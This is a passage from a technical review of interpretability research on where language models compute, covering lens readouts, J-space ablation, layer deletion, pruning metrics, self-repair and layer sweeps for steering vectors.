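The method also works for plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued with a line ending in "coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of that line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

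### Arithmetic in order

Two-hop questions have one unstated step. To study a longer chain of steps, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answers with 49. The model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49, but writes only 49.

At the last token, none of the three numbers appears in the lens through roughly the first third of the layers. They then rise together in the lens's ranking until about 71% depth, where they separate and 21 reaches the top first. The number 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that changing the numbers affects the calculation at these depths.

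The eight points between 21 and 42 are only two steps between measured layers, so the timing is approximate, but the order matters more. This calculation also happens later than the two-hop lookups, which the Llama and Pythia models had usually completed by the middle of the stack. The models and methods differ, but each step in a chain of dependent steps needs layers, so some of the chain may have to happen late. The late third clearly does reason in this case, but it does so because the chain is long and later steps depend on earlier ones, which doesn't require late layers to specialise in reasoning.

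### Removing the J-space in fourteen tasks

Swapping shows that the model uses a particular concept. To test which abilities depend on such concepts in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest contents of Sonnet 4.5's J-space, the small part of the hidden state made up of lens vectors. They did this at each token and at every layer in a chosen range by removing the hidden state's components along the ten most active lens vectors. They kept the components for any word among the ten most likely next tokens in an unaltered run, to avoid simply deleting the answer the model was about to give. The light, medium and heavy versions of the removal covered different ranges of layers.

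Heavy removal reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, most next-word predictions changed much less. Where they did change, the model stayed fluent but made a more generic guess, for instance when the next word depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

Across fourteen tasks, the results split into groups:

- Even heavy removal had almost no effect on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (finding a phrase in a paragraph), picking the odd one out, classifying sentiment, or judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
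- Scores fell well below those of the unaltered, smaller Haiku 4.5 on two-hop questions, TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions without answer options), analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, and decoding a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet.
- GSM8K word problems held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the GSM8K result by saying that a model that writes out its intermediate results no longer has to hold them in its J-space. This fits the arithmetic example, since a model that has written "21" can read it back through attention and start the next step from the first layer.

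The distinction between recall and reasoning doesn't explain which tasks fail without the J-space. Performance on TriviaQA fell, even though its questions may need only a fact and Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere count one-step recall among the automatic tasks that don't need the J-space. MMLU also tests knowledge, and some of its questions require reasoning, but performance on it held up.

The format of the answer explains the split better. Performance held up on tasks where the model selects from listed options, a few labels or the words of a paragraph, and fell on tasks where it has to produce the content itself. Another possibility is that many TriviaQA questions are two-hop questions, because they describe a person or place indirectly and then ask about it. The removal may also delete the answer itself. It exempts words the model is about to write, but if the model retrieves the answer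 while reading the question, the answer's lens vector may already be active several tokens earlier, where the exemption doesn't apply. Asking TriviaQA questions with answer options, and MMLU questions without them, would help separate these explanations.

Swaps in single-step prompts show that recall can at least use this content. In prompts such as "the capital of France is", the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China", and they did the same with months, animals and number words. The answer changed to fit the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries switched most reliably and number words least. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original word was barely active in the lens before the swap.

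Two tasks that use the same information can also differ in whether they depend on the J-space. With a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states at the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both cases, so the word can be readable without affecting the task.

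The fourteen-task test provides little evidence about the middle and late thirds separately, because it was designed to vary how much the researchers removed. A smaller experiment found a difference by depth. The model needed lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept when instructed to, and those in late layers to name the concept. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

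### Rules that do not depend on the words

Some reasoning involves patterns that, unlike facts and numbers, have no obvious name. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that represent such rules regardless of the words used. They gave models two complete examples of one of six rules, then the first three words of a third example.

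Their probes read what each layer adds to the residual stream, $\Delta_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$, instead of the whole hidden state, so a probe's accuracy at a layer depends little on information that earlier layers had already written. They trained each probe on sequences from one set of words and tested it on sequences from another set with no words in common, so it could not succeed by memorising words.

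Probes for the rule did best on the middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, probes for the last visible word did worse at roughly the same depth, which suggests that these layers represent more about the rule and less about the wording. The five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families showed the same general pattern, but at different depths. In Qwen3-4B, the attention heads that Zhang and colleagues associate with combining information were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while in Qwen3-14B they covered a broader range.

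The researchers identified these heads by measuring the length of each head's output vector as the model solved ten GSM8K problems. They looked for pairs that together carried information about the next step that neither head carried alone. Removing the highest-ranked heads in Gemma 3 12B lowered GSM8K accuracy faster than removing random heads, and removing the lowest-ranked heads had the least effect. Skipping whole layers in the middle of Qwen3-8B disturbed later layers more than skipping layers elsewhere.

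This evidence supports a special role for the middle layers better than the probes for correct answers did, because it combines transfer between vocabularies with removal of heads. But the transfer and removal experiments use different tasks. Solving a word problem requires much more than recognising ABBA, and removing heads can damage many abilities at once. The experiments show that middle layers matter for arithmetic and that they write abstract patterns, but not that the arithmetic depends on those patterns.

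### Moving written reasoning into a direct answer

Since writing out the steps helps so much, the model's hidden states during those steps may contain the solution. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on GSM8K in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They let a model solve a problem step by step and saved its hidden states. They then told the model to give only the final answer to the same problem, and replaced its hidden state at the last prompt token with a single saved state from the same layer.

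Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written steps and 8.7% without them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 89.2% and 19.8%. The next table gives the average percentage of patches that led to a correct answer.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 32.7 (layer 17 of 32) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.9 | 27.9 | 33.8 | 35.3 (layer 28 of 28) |

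In both models, at least one patch worked for more than 99% of the problems, including most of those the model had got wrong when it wrote out its steps. This result is less impressive than it may seem, because each problem allowed a patch from every written token at about half the layers. As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer.

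Many successful patches may have worked more by transferring a tendency to start explaining than by transferring the solution. In Llama, patches often made the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution and 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer. Patches from the earliest quarter of the written steps worked best, although the model had done the least calculation by then. When the model had fewer than 25 tokens for its answer, patches from the last quarter did better, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer.

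In Qwen, patching worked best after layer 28, the last layer, where 35.3% of patches led to a correct answer. A patch there can directly change only the next token, so starting the reply with a different word was evidently enough. This late peak is therefore not good evidence that late layers contain solutions. The results do show where a patch can push a model into written reasoning, which is useful for steering.

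### Passing middle-layer states to the next token

A model can also keep its unspoken results if its design lets them skip the trip through words. In an ordinary transformer, layer 13 can attend to what earlier tokens held after layer 12, but it has no direct access to their deeper states, even though the model has already computed them. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *T²MLR*, added such access. Their model saves a state from a deeper layer $e$ at each token and mixes it into a shallower layer $s$ at the next token, using learned gates. The saved state is

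$$R_t = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(h_{e,t} + R_{t-1}\big)$$

where RMSNorm is a form of layer normalisation. The state can carry results forward over many tokens, because each $R_t$ includes the one before it. The principle is close to that of back-patching, except that the deeper state moves to the next token and the model learns during training how to use it.

They trained versions of a small 30-layer model, each looping over a different range of layers, and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense.

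| Layers in the loop | Relative depth | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 42.8 |
| 1 to 30 | 3–100% | 43.4 |
| 5 to 26 | 17–87% | 43.7 |
| 9 to 22 | 30–73% | 44.0 |
| 13 to 18 | 43–60% | 44.1 |
| 15 to 16 | 50–53% | 42.9 |

A loop over six layers in the middle did best, and a loop over all the layers gained less than half as much. The differences are small, and Cai and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so the exact ranking is unreliable. But loops over the middle layers also did better than the full loop after further training on five reasoning tasks, including word problems and tracing a path through a network. In a separate test with loops of equal length, the middle position again worked best. Next-word prediction, by contrast, generally improved as the loop covered more layers, but neither the full loop nor the two-layer loop beat the model without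 a loop.

The comparison gives the new design an advantage in training time, which was about two to four times as long. An ordinary transformer trained for the same time could overtake the small looped model on the benchmarks. The new design adds at most about 8% overhead per generated token, so its benefit comes mainly when people use the model.

After the loop was added to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, brief training on mathematics gave a GSM8K score of 39.9, compared with 35.8 after the same training without the loop. The MATH500 score was 18.0 with the loop and 12.8 without it. This loop ran from layer 5 to layer 28 of 32, three-quarters of the stack, so these gains are better evidence for carrying hidden states forward than for using the middle third in particular.

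## Deleting and swapping layers

Removing J-space content takes away a small part of the hidden state across many layers. A cruder experiment is to delete one whole layer, both attention and feed-forward parts, and see what the model can no longer do. This can test whether late layers specialise in reasoning and facts, because deleting one should then hurt those abilities in particular. Most models predict ordinary text nearly as well without one of their middle layers, but deleting certain layers ruins their answers to word problems. Those layers are around the middle of Llama 3.1 8B but near the top of Qwen 2.5 7B.

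### Ordinary text with a layer missing

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from trained models and, in a separate test, ran neighbouring layers in the wrong order. They did not retrain the models. Write $F_\ell(h)$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream when its input is $h$. Layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ normally turn $h$ into

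$$h + F_\ell(h) + F_{\ell+1}\big(h + F_\ell(h)\big)$$

Deleting layer $\ell$ leaves $h + F_{\ell+1}(h)$. Swapping the two layers gives

$$h + F_{\ell+1}(h) + F_\ell\big(h + F_{\ell+1}(h)\big)$$

After a swap, both layers still contribute, but layer $\ell+1$ no longer receives what layer $\ell$ adds. A swap therefore does little harm if neither layer relies much on its neighbour's output.

Lad and colleagues deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of varied text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. In the middle layers, swaps did less damage than deletions, so neighbouring layers there seem to work fairly independently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had earlier found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity,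 a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Lad and colleagues also found that the first layer was crucial. Without it, every model spread its probability over a huge number of tokens. They see this layer as an extension of the embedding, since the rest of the model never receives raw embeddings in normal use. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

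### Four proposed stages

To explain this pattern, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages, which they call detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They looked for signs of each stage in models from five families.

Detokenization joins word pieces into words and names. Attention heads in early layers attend mostly to the few tokens just before the current one, while heads in deeper layers attend further back. Some early heads respond specifically to words made of several tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a word like "shenanigans" to its last piece. This agrees with the experiments on athletes' names in the same model, where early attention combined first names and surnames.

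The evidence for feature engineering comes from probes for word meaning. The probe classifies whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. At the peak, the logit lens predictions were still spread over many tokens. Word meaning is therefore easiest to read well before the model's next-token prediction narrows, although the probes don't show that later layers use this information.

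Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, so $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives its direct effect on every token's score. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few. Prediction ensembling starts about halfway through the models, where prediction neurons begin to appear, and these neurons are most common at around 85% depth. To test whether they work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect from the neurons' activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

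In the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons become dominant. This stage, called residual sharpening, removes unlikely candidates for the next token. It begins close to the border at 92% depth that the Jacobian lens showed in Claude. When Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice, predictions became more certain if the block came from the second half of the model.

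The second half of the model mainly turns existing content into predictions, and none of the four stages is a reasoning stage. This conflicts with *CogSteer*'s account of the late layers, but most of the evidence comes from ordinary text, where few tokens require reasoning. Lad and colleagues say that the borders between stages are approximate, that one layer can carry out several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

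### Losses by task

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted one layer at a time and tested the models on a wider range of tasks. One was key-value retrieval, in which the model has to return the value stored under a given key. The table shows the approximate largest losses in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Form of the test | Largest loss | Layers whose deletion hurts |
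|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama 3.1 8B | fixed answers | 30 | early ones |
| Key-value retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B | fixed answers | 80 | first few |
| Key-value retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | fixed answers | 60 | first two, and less so some middle ones |
| MathQA | Llama 3.1 8B | fixed answers | 6 | early and middle ones |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | written solution | over 50 | several, including 6, 23 and 35 |
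| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | written solution | 60 or more | early and middle ones |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers, while reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. The GSM8K results only partly support the claim about reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, the layers that mattered most were 6, 23 and 35, counting from 0. Layer 6 is in the early third of the model (19% depth), layer 23 is at the very end of the middle third (67%), and layer 35 is at the top (100%). In Llama, none of the layers that mattered most for GSM8K were late.

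The retrieval results are also weaker evidence than they look. He, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B copies names from the prompt in the second half of its layers, and that more than one group of those layers can do the copying. If Llama is similarly redundant, deleting any single late layer would leave retrieval intact even though late layers normally contribute to it.

Song and colleagues then removed individual attention heads. In LLaMA-1 7B, retrieval had worsened when layers 8 and 10 were missing, and removing single heads from layer 8 lowered the score by up to 5 points. The effect was much larger in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, where removing certain heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, while removing most other heads made little or no difference. Heads in this model share some of their computation in groups, and removing heads from the same group caused similar losses.

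### Scoring an answer and writing one

For HellaSwag and retrieval in the table, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to fixed answers, while for GSM8K the model had to write out a solution. To see how much this difference matters, Song and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU in both ways. With fixed answers, accuracy fell mostly when they deleted the earliest layers, but when the models had to write an answer, deleting middle and late layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

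The questions were the same, so this shows that later layers can seem more important just because the model has to generate text. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports a similar split in Mistral-7B. Removing eight attention or feed-forward parts hardly changed scores on multiple-choice and retrieval tasks, but performance on generation tasks collapsed.

Errors can build up during generation. If a deletion changes 5% of the model's top predictions, each independently, the chance that a 100-token solution contains no changed token is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Many changes, such as a synonym, are harmless, but one wrong digit can spoil everything after it. When the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, it only has to score the right one above the others.

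But generation is only part of the explanation. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and had the models write answers to mathematics problems and TriviaQA questions. Deleting the most important layers lowered accuracy in mathematics by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drop was 10% to 30%, and no layer stood out. However, TriviaQA answers can be very short, which leaves less room for errors to build up.

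Summaries make a better comparison because they are longer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries of news articles stayed largely stable unless a deletion garbled the model's text in general. Scores for mathematics and programming fell sharply when particular layers were deleted. A changed word usually does less damage to a summary than to a calculation, but that doesn't explain why some layers matter more than others for mathematics, since mathematical solutions have to be exact whichever layer is missing.

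### Whether the last layer of Qwen3-8B reasons

Song and colleagues call layer 35 the final layer of Qwen3-8B, which it is if the count starts at 0. Like an adapter at the last layer, it can directly change only the next token at each position, so it can contribute to a longer chain of reasoning only through the tokens the model writes.

Layer 35 may still do some of the calculation. In the arithmetic example from Opus 4.5, the final result ranked first in the lens readout only in the last layers. But the drop in Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score could also have other causes. The hidden state after layer 34 may already contain the right digit in a format that the unembedding can't read. One of the important heads may copy numbers from the problem into the solution, or keep the model from repeating itself. In each case, the score would fall even though the reasoning before layer 35 was intact.

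Song and colleagues measured only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Their MMLU results for the same model favour an output role, because deleting late layers did little harm when the model only had to rank fixed answers. However, MMLU requires less calculation than GSM8K. A more direct test would be to train a small correction from layer 34 to the output, as the tuned lens does, and check whether it restores the correct digits.

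Shrestha and colleagues did test calculation separately from writing, though in other models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 200 problems with one-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and measured the probability of the correct digit as the next token. Deleting layers near the middle of the model greatly reduced this probability and the share of problems where the correct digit was the most likely next token. The model didn't have to write any steps, so the deletions must have damaged either the arithmetic or the model's ability to express the result.

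The written solutions suggest that the model often fails at the arithmetic. With layer 23 missing, Qwen 2.5 7B still wrote fluently and chose the right steps. It correctly worked out that someone reads 0.4 pages per minute and divided 120 pages by that speed, but got 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Nepal and colleagues also found that removing the same layers lowered accuracy on problems of all five difficulty levels, which fits damage to a basic skill better than damage to long reasoning.

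These layers are at different depths in the two models. Counting from 0, layer 23 is at 86% depth in Qwen 2.5 7B, while the critical layers in Llama 3.1 8B are 15 and 18, at 50% and 59%. The Qwen result therefore gives some support to *CogSteer*'s claim about late layers, but the Llama result doesn't. Even in Qwen, layer 23 matters for more than mathematics, because Shrestha and colleagues found that deleting it also made the model leave many more brackets unbalanced in its code.

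Nepal and colleagues also deleted the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately. In layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, both parts contributed to the loss. In layer 18 of Llama, deleting attention had little effect, while deleting the feed-forward part did about as much damage as deleting the whole layer. That layer contributes mainly by processing each position separately rather than by moving information between tokens.

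### After distillation

Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Song and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and concluded that distillation spreads the ability to reason more evenly across the layers. The distilled model scored higher on GSM8K and was slightly less affected by deleting deeper layers, but deleting early or middle layers still greatly hurt its performance. Removing single heads had small effects, up to 3 points at layer 12, 1.5 at layer 18 and 0.8 at layer 30.

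They also swapped parts between the two models. Putting the original model's attention output matrix into a single layer of the distilled model lowered the score by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers, and by less in later ones. When they replaced these matrices cumulatively, the score fell by up to 40 points within the first few layers, then gradually approached that of the original Llama. This could mean that early layers hold much of what the model gained from distillation, or that weights from different training runs work badly together. The second would explain why the drop was largest when only a few layers had changed.

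Nepal and colleagues found no such reorganisation. They compared four versions of each model: base, instruction-tuned, distilled, and trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The same layers were critical in all four. Distillation may make a model somewhat more robust, but there is little evidence that it moves mathematical ability to a different depth.

### Self-repair and removable layers

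When a layer is deleted, other components can make up for its absence, which hides what the layer normally does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this self-repair for whole attention layers in experiments on factual recall, so deleting a layer may not show whether facts come from it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. They replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and compared the change in the score with the change in the direct effect (DE):

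$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

Some of this happens without any other layer responding. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which gives a smaller factor $S'$ and therefore magnifies everything that remains. If nothing else changes, the effect on the score is

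$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

As an invented example, suppose the original score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Deleting a layer zeroes all its heads, and zeroing a head can change the length of the stream especially strongly.

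Another part of the repair comes from a few feed-forward neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components have written. When an earlier component is missing, these neurons have less to erase, so the final score drops by less. Different neurons do this on different prompts. The repair is usually incomplete and very uneven. Sometimes it overshoots, and the model predicts the right token more strongly without the head.

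Plain redundancy can also hide a layer's role. Suppose two layers each add 3 to the score for "Paris", and "London" scores 2. Deleting either layer leaves "Paris" ahead by 1, and only deleting both changes the answer. Testing one deletion at a time would make both layers look unimportant, although all of the support for "Paris" comes from them.

### Choosing layers to prune

Engineers also delete layers, or "prune" models, to make them smaller and faster. Their results helped spread the idea that deep layers do little. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of layers from Llama 2 70B. The first removals left MMLU scores largely intact but immediately lowered scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag, so they inferred that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for facts. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2025) reports a related result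 for both removing and reordering layers. As Nepal and colleagues summarise it, models can be robust to such changes on some tasks but are very sensitive to them on multi-step reasoning.

Gromov and colleagues chose which layers to remove by cosine similarity, a measure of how far a layer turns the vectors that pass through it. If a layer's input is $x$ and its output is $y$, its score is

$$1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

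averaged over many tokens. A score near zero means that the layer hardly changes the direction of the vectors. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, show that such a layer can still be essential. They prove that a transformer can answer every question correctly with all its layers and none without the layer that has the lowest score. This can happen because later layers amplify a small change, while other layers make large changes that don't affect the answer.

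Real models come close enough to this extreme that the measure is unreliable. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, has a low cosine score, but deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Over the 28 middle layers of three models, the correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo.

Hinostroza and colleagues instead delete each layer and measure the accuracy that remains. With $A$ for the full model's accuracy, $A_{-\ell}$ for its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ for the accuracy expected from guessing, the relevance of the layer is

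$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\ 0)}{\max(A - r,\ 0)}$$

If a model scores 65% on questions with four options and 45% without a layer, the layer's relevance is 0.5, because removing it halves the model's advantage over guessing. A negative value means the model does better without the layer.

By this measure, a layer's importance depends heavily on the task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and by about 1% on a programming one. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy in mathematics by about 25% but lowered it in programming by about 6%. A layer's importance also changed when other layers were deleted, as one would expect if layers can replace one another.

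The measure used to choose which layers to delete also affects Gromov and colleagues' conclusion about reasoning. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B by cosine similarity, HellaSwag and GSM8K scores fell early, as in the original study. When they pruned by accuracy, the model kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, and GSM8K scores hardly changed after the first two deletions. So reasoning tasks don't need every layer, and some of the earlier losses came from removing the wrong ones. HellaSwag is also a doubtful test of reasoning, since Song and colleagues use it to test commonsense knowledge.

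After further training, it matters much less which layers are deleted. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted a quarter of the layers and then briefly fine-tuned the model, deleting random layers worked nearly as well as choosing them carefully. On these benchmarks, the remaining layers can evidently learn to do most of what the deleted ones did. The choice mattered more when they deleted half of the layers. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score, the fine-tuned models then averaged 42.2 after pruning by accuracy, 31.2 after pruning by cosine similarity and 20.5 after random pruning.

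Models recover less of their ability to write out solutions to math problems. Shrestha and colleagues deleted a quarter of the layers from three models, then retrained all the remaining weights on solutions to GSM8K problems that the original models had written. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the deletion. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally, while Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

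Longer reasoning is even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B and gave it increasing numbers of tokens to reason with. With one layer missing, the model still benefited from the extra tokens in most tests. With two or three missing, it hardly improved, although its MMLU scores fell only gradually. A related model with a single layer missing often got stuck in a loop, rechecking the same cases or repeating one line of a calculation. Changing how the models sampled tokens did not solve the problem. These failures show that a stable MMLU score is weak evidence about what a layer contributes. They don't show that the missing layers did the reasoning, because a loop can start with an error in a single token.

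## Adding steering vectors at different layers

Adding a steering vector at one layer at a time, with every layer left in place, tests where a change alters a model's behavior. This is more direct than deleting layers, which shows only what the model cannot do without them. The best layers for steering an attitude such as sycophancy are mostly between 35% and 70% of the model's depth, which partly supports *CogSteer*'s advice to intervene in the middle. When the aim is to make the model write a particular word, a vector added in the middle can have no effect while one added near the top works. Some studies of attitude steering score only one word, such as "Yes" or "No", which may explain part of the conflicting advice about layers.

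### Building a vector from contrasting examples

Most steering vectors come from pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. For sycophancy, the two texts might share a question, with one ending in an answer that flatters the user and the other in an answer that does not. The experimenter runs the model on both and saves the hidden state at the last token after each layer. The experiments in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) used the last token because attention gives it information from all the earlier ones. With $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ for the two texts in pair $i$, the difference at layer $\ell$ and the steering vector are

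$$\delta_{\ell,i} = h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-), \qquad v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{\ell,i}$$

While the model writes, the experimenter adds the vector to the hidden states at the same layer:

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour.

In an invented example with two numbers per hidden state, the first pair of texts gives $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and the second gives $(4, 3)$ and $(2, 0)$. The differences are $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 3)$, and the steering vector is their average, $(2, 1)$. The first number differs by 2 in both pairs, while the differences in the second number partly cancel out. With $\alpha = 1.5$, steering turns the state $(1, 1)$ into $(4, 2.5)$.

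*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), by Rimsky and colleagues, introduced this version of the method. An earlier version used a single pair of prompts and added the vector at the first token. Rimsky and colleagues averaged over a dataset of pairs and added the vector at every position after the prompt, but at only one layer. They chose that layer by trying one layer after another for each behaviour.

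Such sweeps helped make the middle layers the usual place to steer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports new sweeps over all layers of four models. The best layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, or about 35% to 52% depth. In Qwen2.5, they were 17 to 19 of 28, or 63% to 70% depth. Within a model, the best layer varied slightly between behaviours. In Llama 2, for example, it was layer 11 for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 13 for the other five behaviours. The advice to steer in the middle fits three of these models well, but the best layers in Qwen2.5 straddle the border between the middle and late thirds.

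### Strength relative to the hidden state

A sweep that adds a vector of the same length at every layer has a larger effect where hidden states are shorter. Suppose the vector has length 4, and hidden states have length 10 at layer 8 and length 40 at layer 28. Layer normalisation removes most differences in length, so later computation depends mainly on the direction of the state. If the vector is at right angles to the state, it turns the state by about 22 degrees at layer 8 and about 6 degrees at layer 28. Layer 8 could therefore look like a better place to steer, or look more fragile, only because the vector turned its state further.

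A fair comparison keeps the relative strength constant:

$$\frac{\alpha\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

For this reason, *How Far Can You Steer?* compares layers by relative strength instead of the raw $\alpha$. Vectors computed from each layer's own hidden states may grow along with those states, which would reduce the problem, but they may not necessarily grow at the same rate.

### From London to Paris

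A full sweep is expensive because it needs a separate set of steering runs for each layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposed a score that needs no steering at all. Given $N$ prompts, each with a correct next token $t_i$, the score is the share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer $\ell$ ranks the correct token first:

$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{w}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_w = t_i\Big]$$

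Billa first tested it on five kinds of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0. For each kind, he picked one target answer, such as "November" for sequences. He took the average state of the prompts with that answer, subtracted the average state of the other prompts, and added the difference to the states of the other prompts. The score was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five kinds and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the target answer for each way of choosing the layer.

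| Prompts | Best layer in a full sweep | Highest score | Second-to-last layer | Best layer for a trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences (days, months, letters) | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Word changes (opposites, plurals) | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | – |
| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | – |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

Selecting a layer by its score gave the best layer or one nearly as good. Billa excluded the last layer here because its scores are unreliable. When he included it, this method selected the last layer for geography, and steering at that layer had almost no effect.

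But always using the second-to-last layer worked just as well for three kinds of prompts and only somewhat worse for the other two. Most of the benefit therefore comes from steering late, and the score adds a little. Both the score and the effect of steering rise with depth, and their correlation was 0.51 after Billa controlled for the layer number. The results for word changes and analogies are uncertain because their target-answer averages came from only four and three prompts, respectively.

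The trained probe separated target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. The tuned lens was also a worse guide to where steering works than the logit lens, although it decodes answers at earlier layers. For analogies, steering at the layer chosen with the tuned lens had only 8% of the effect of steering at the best layer.

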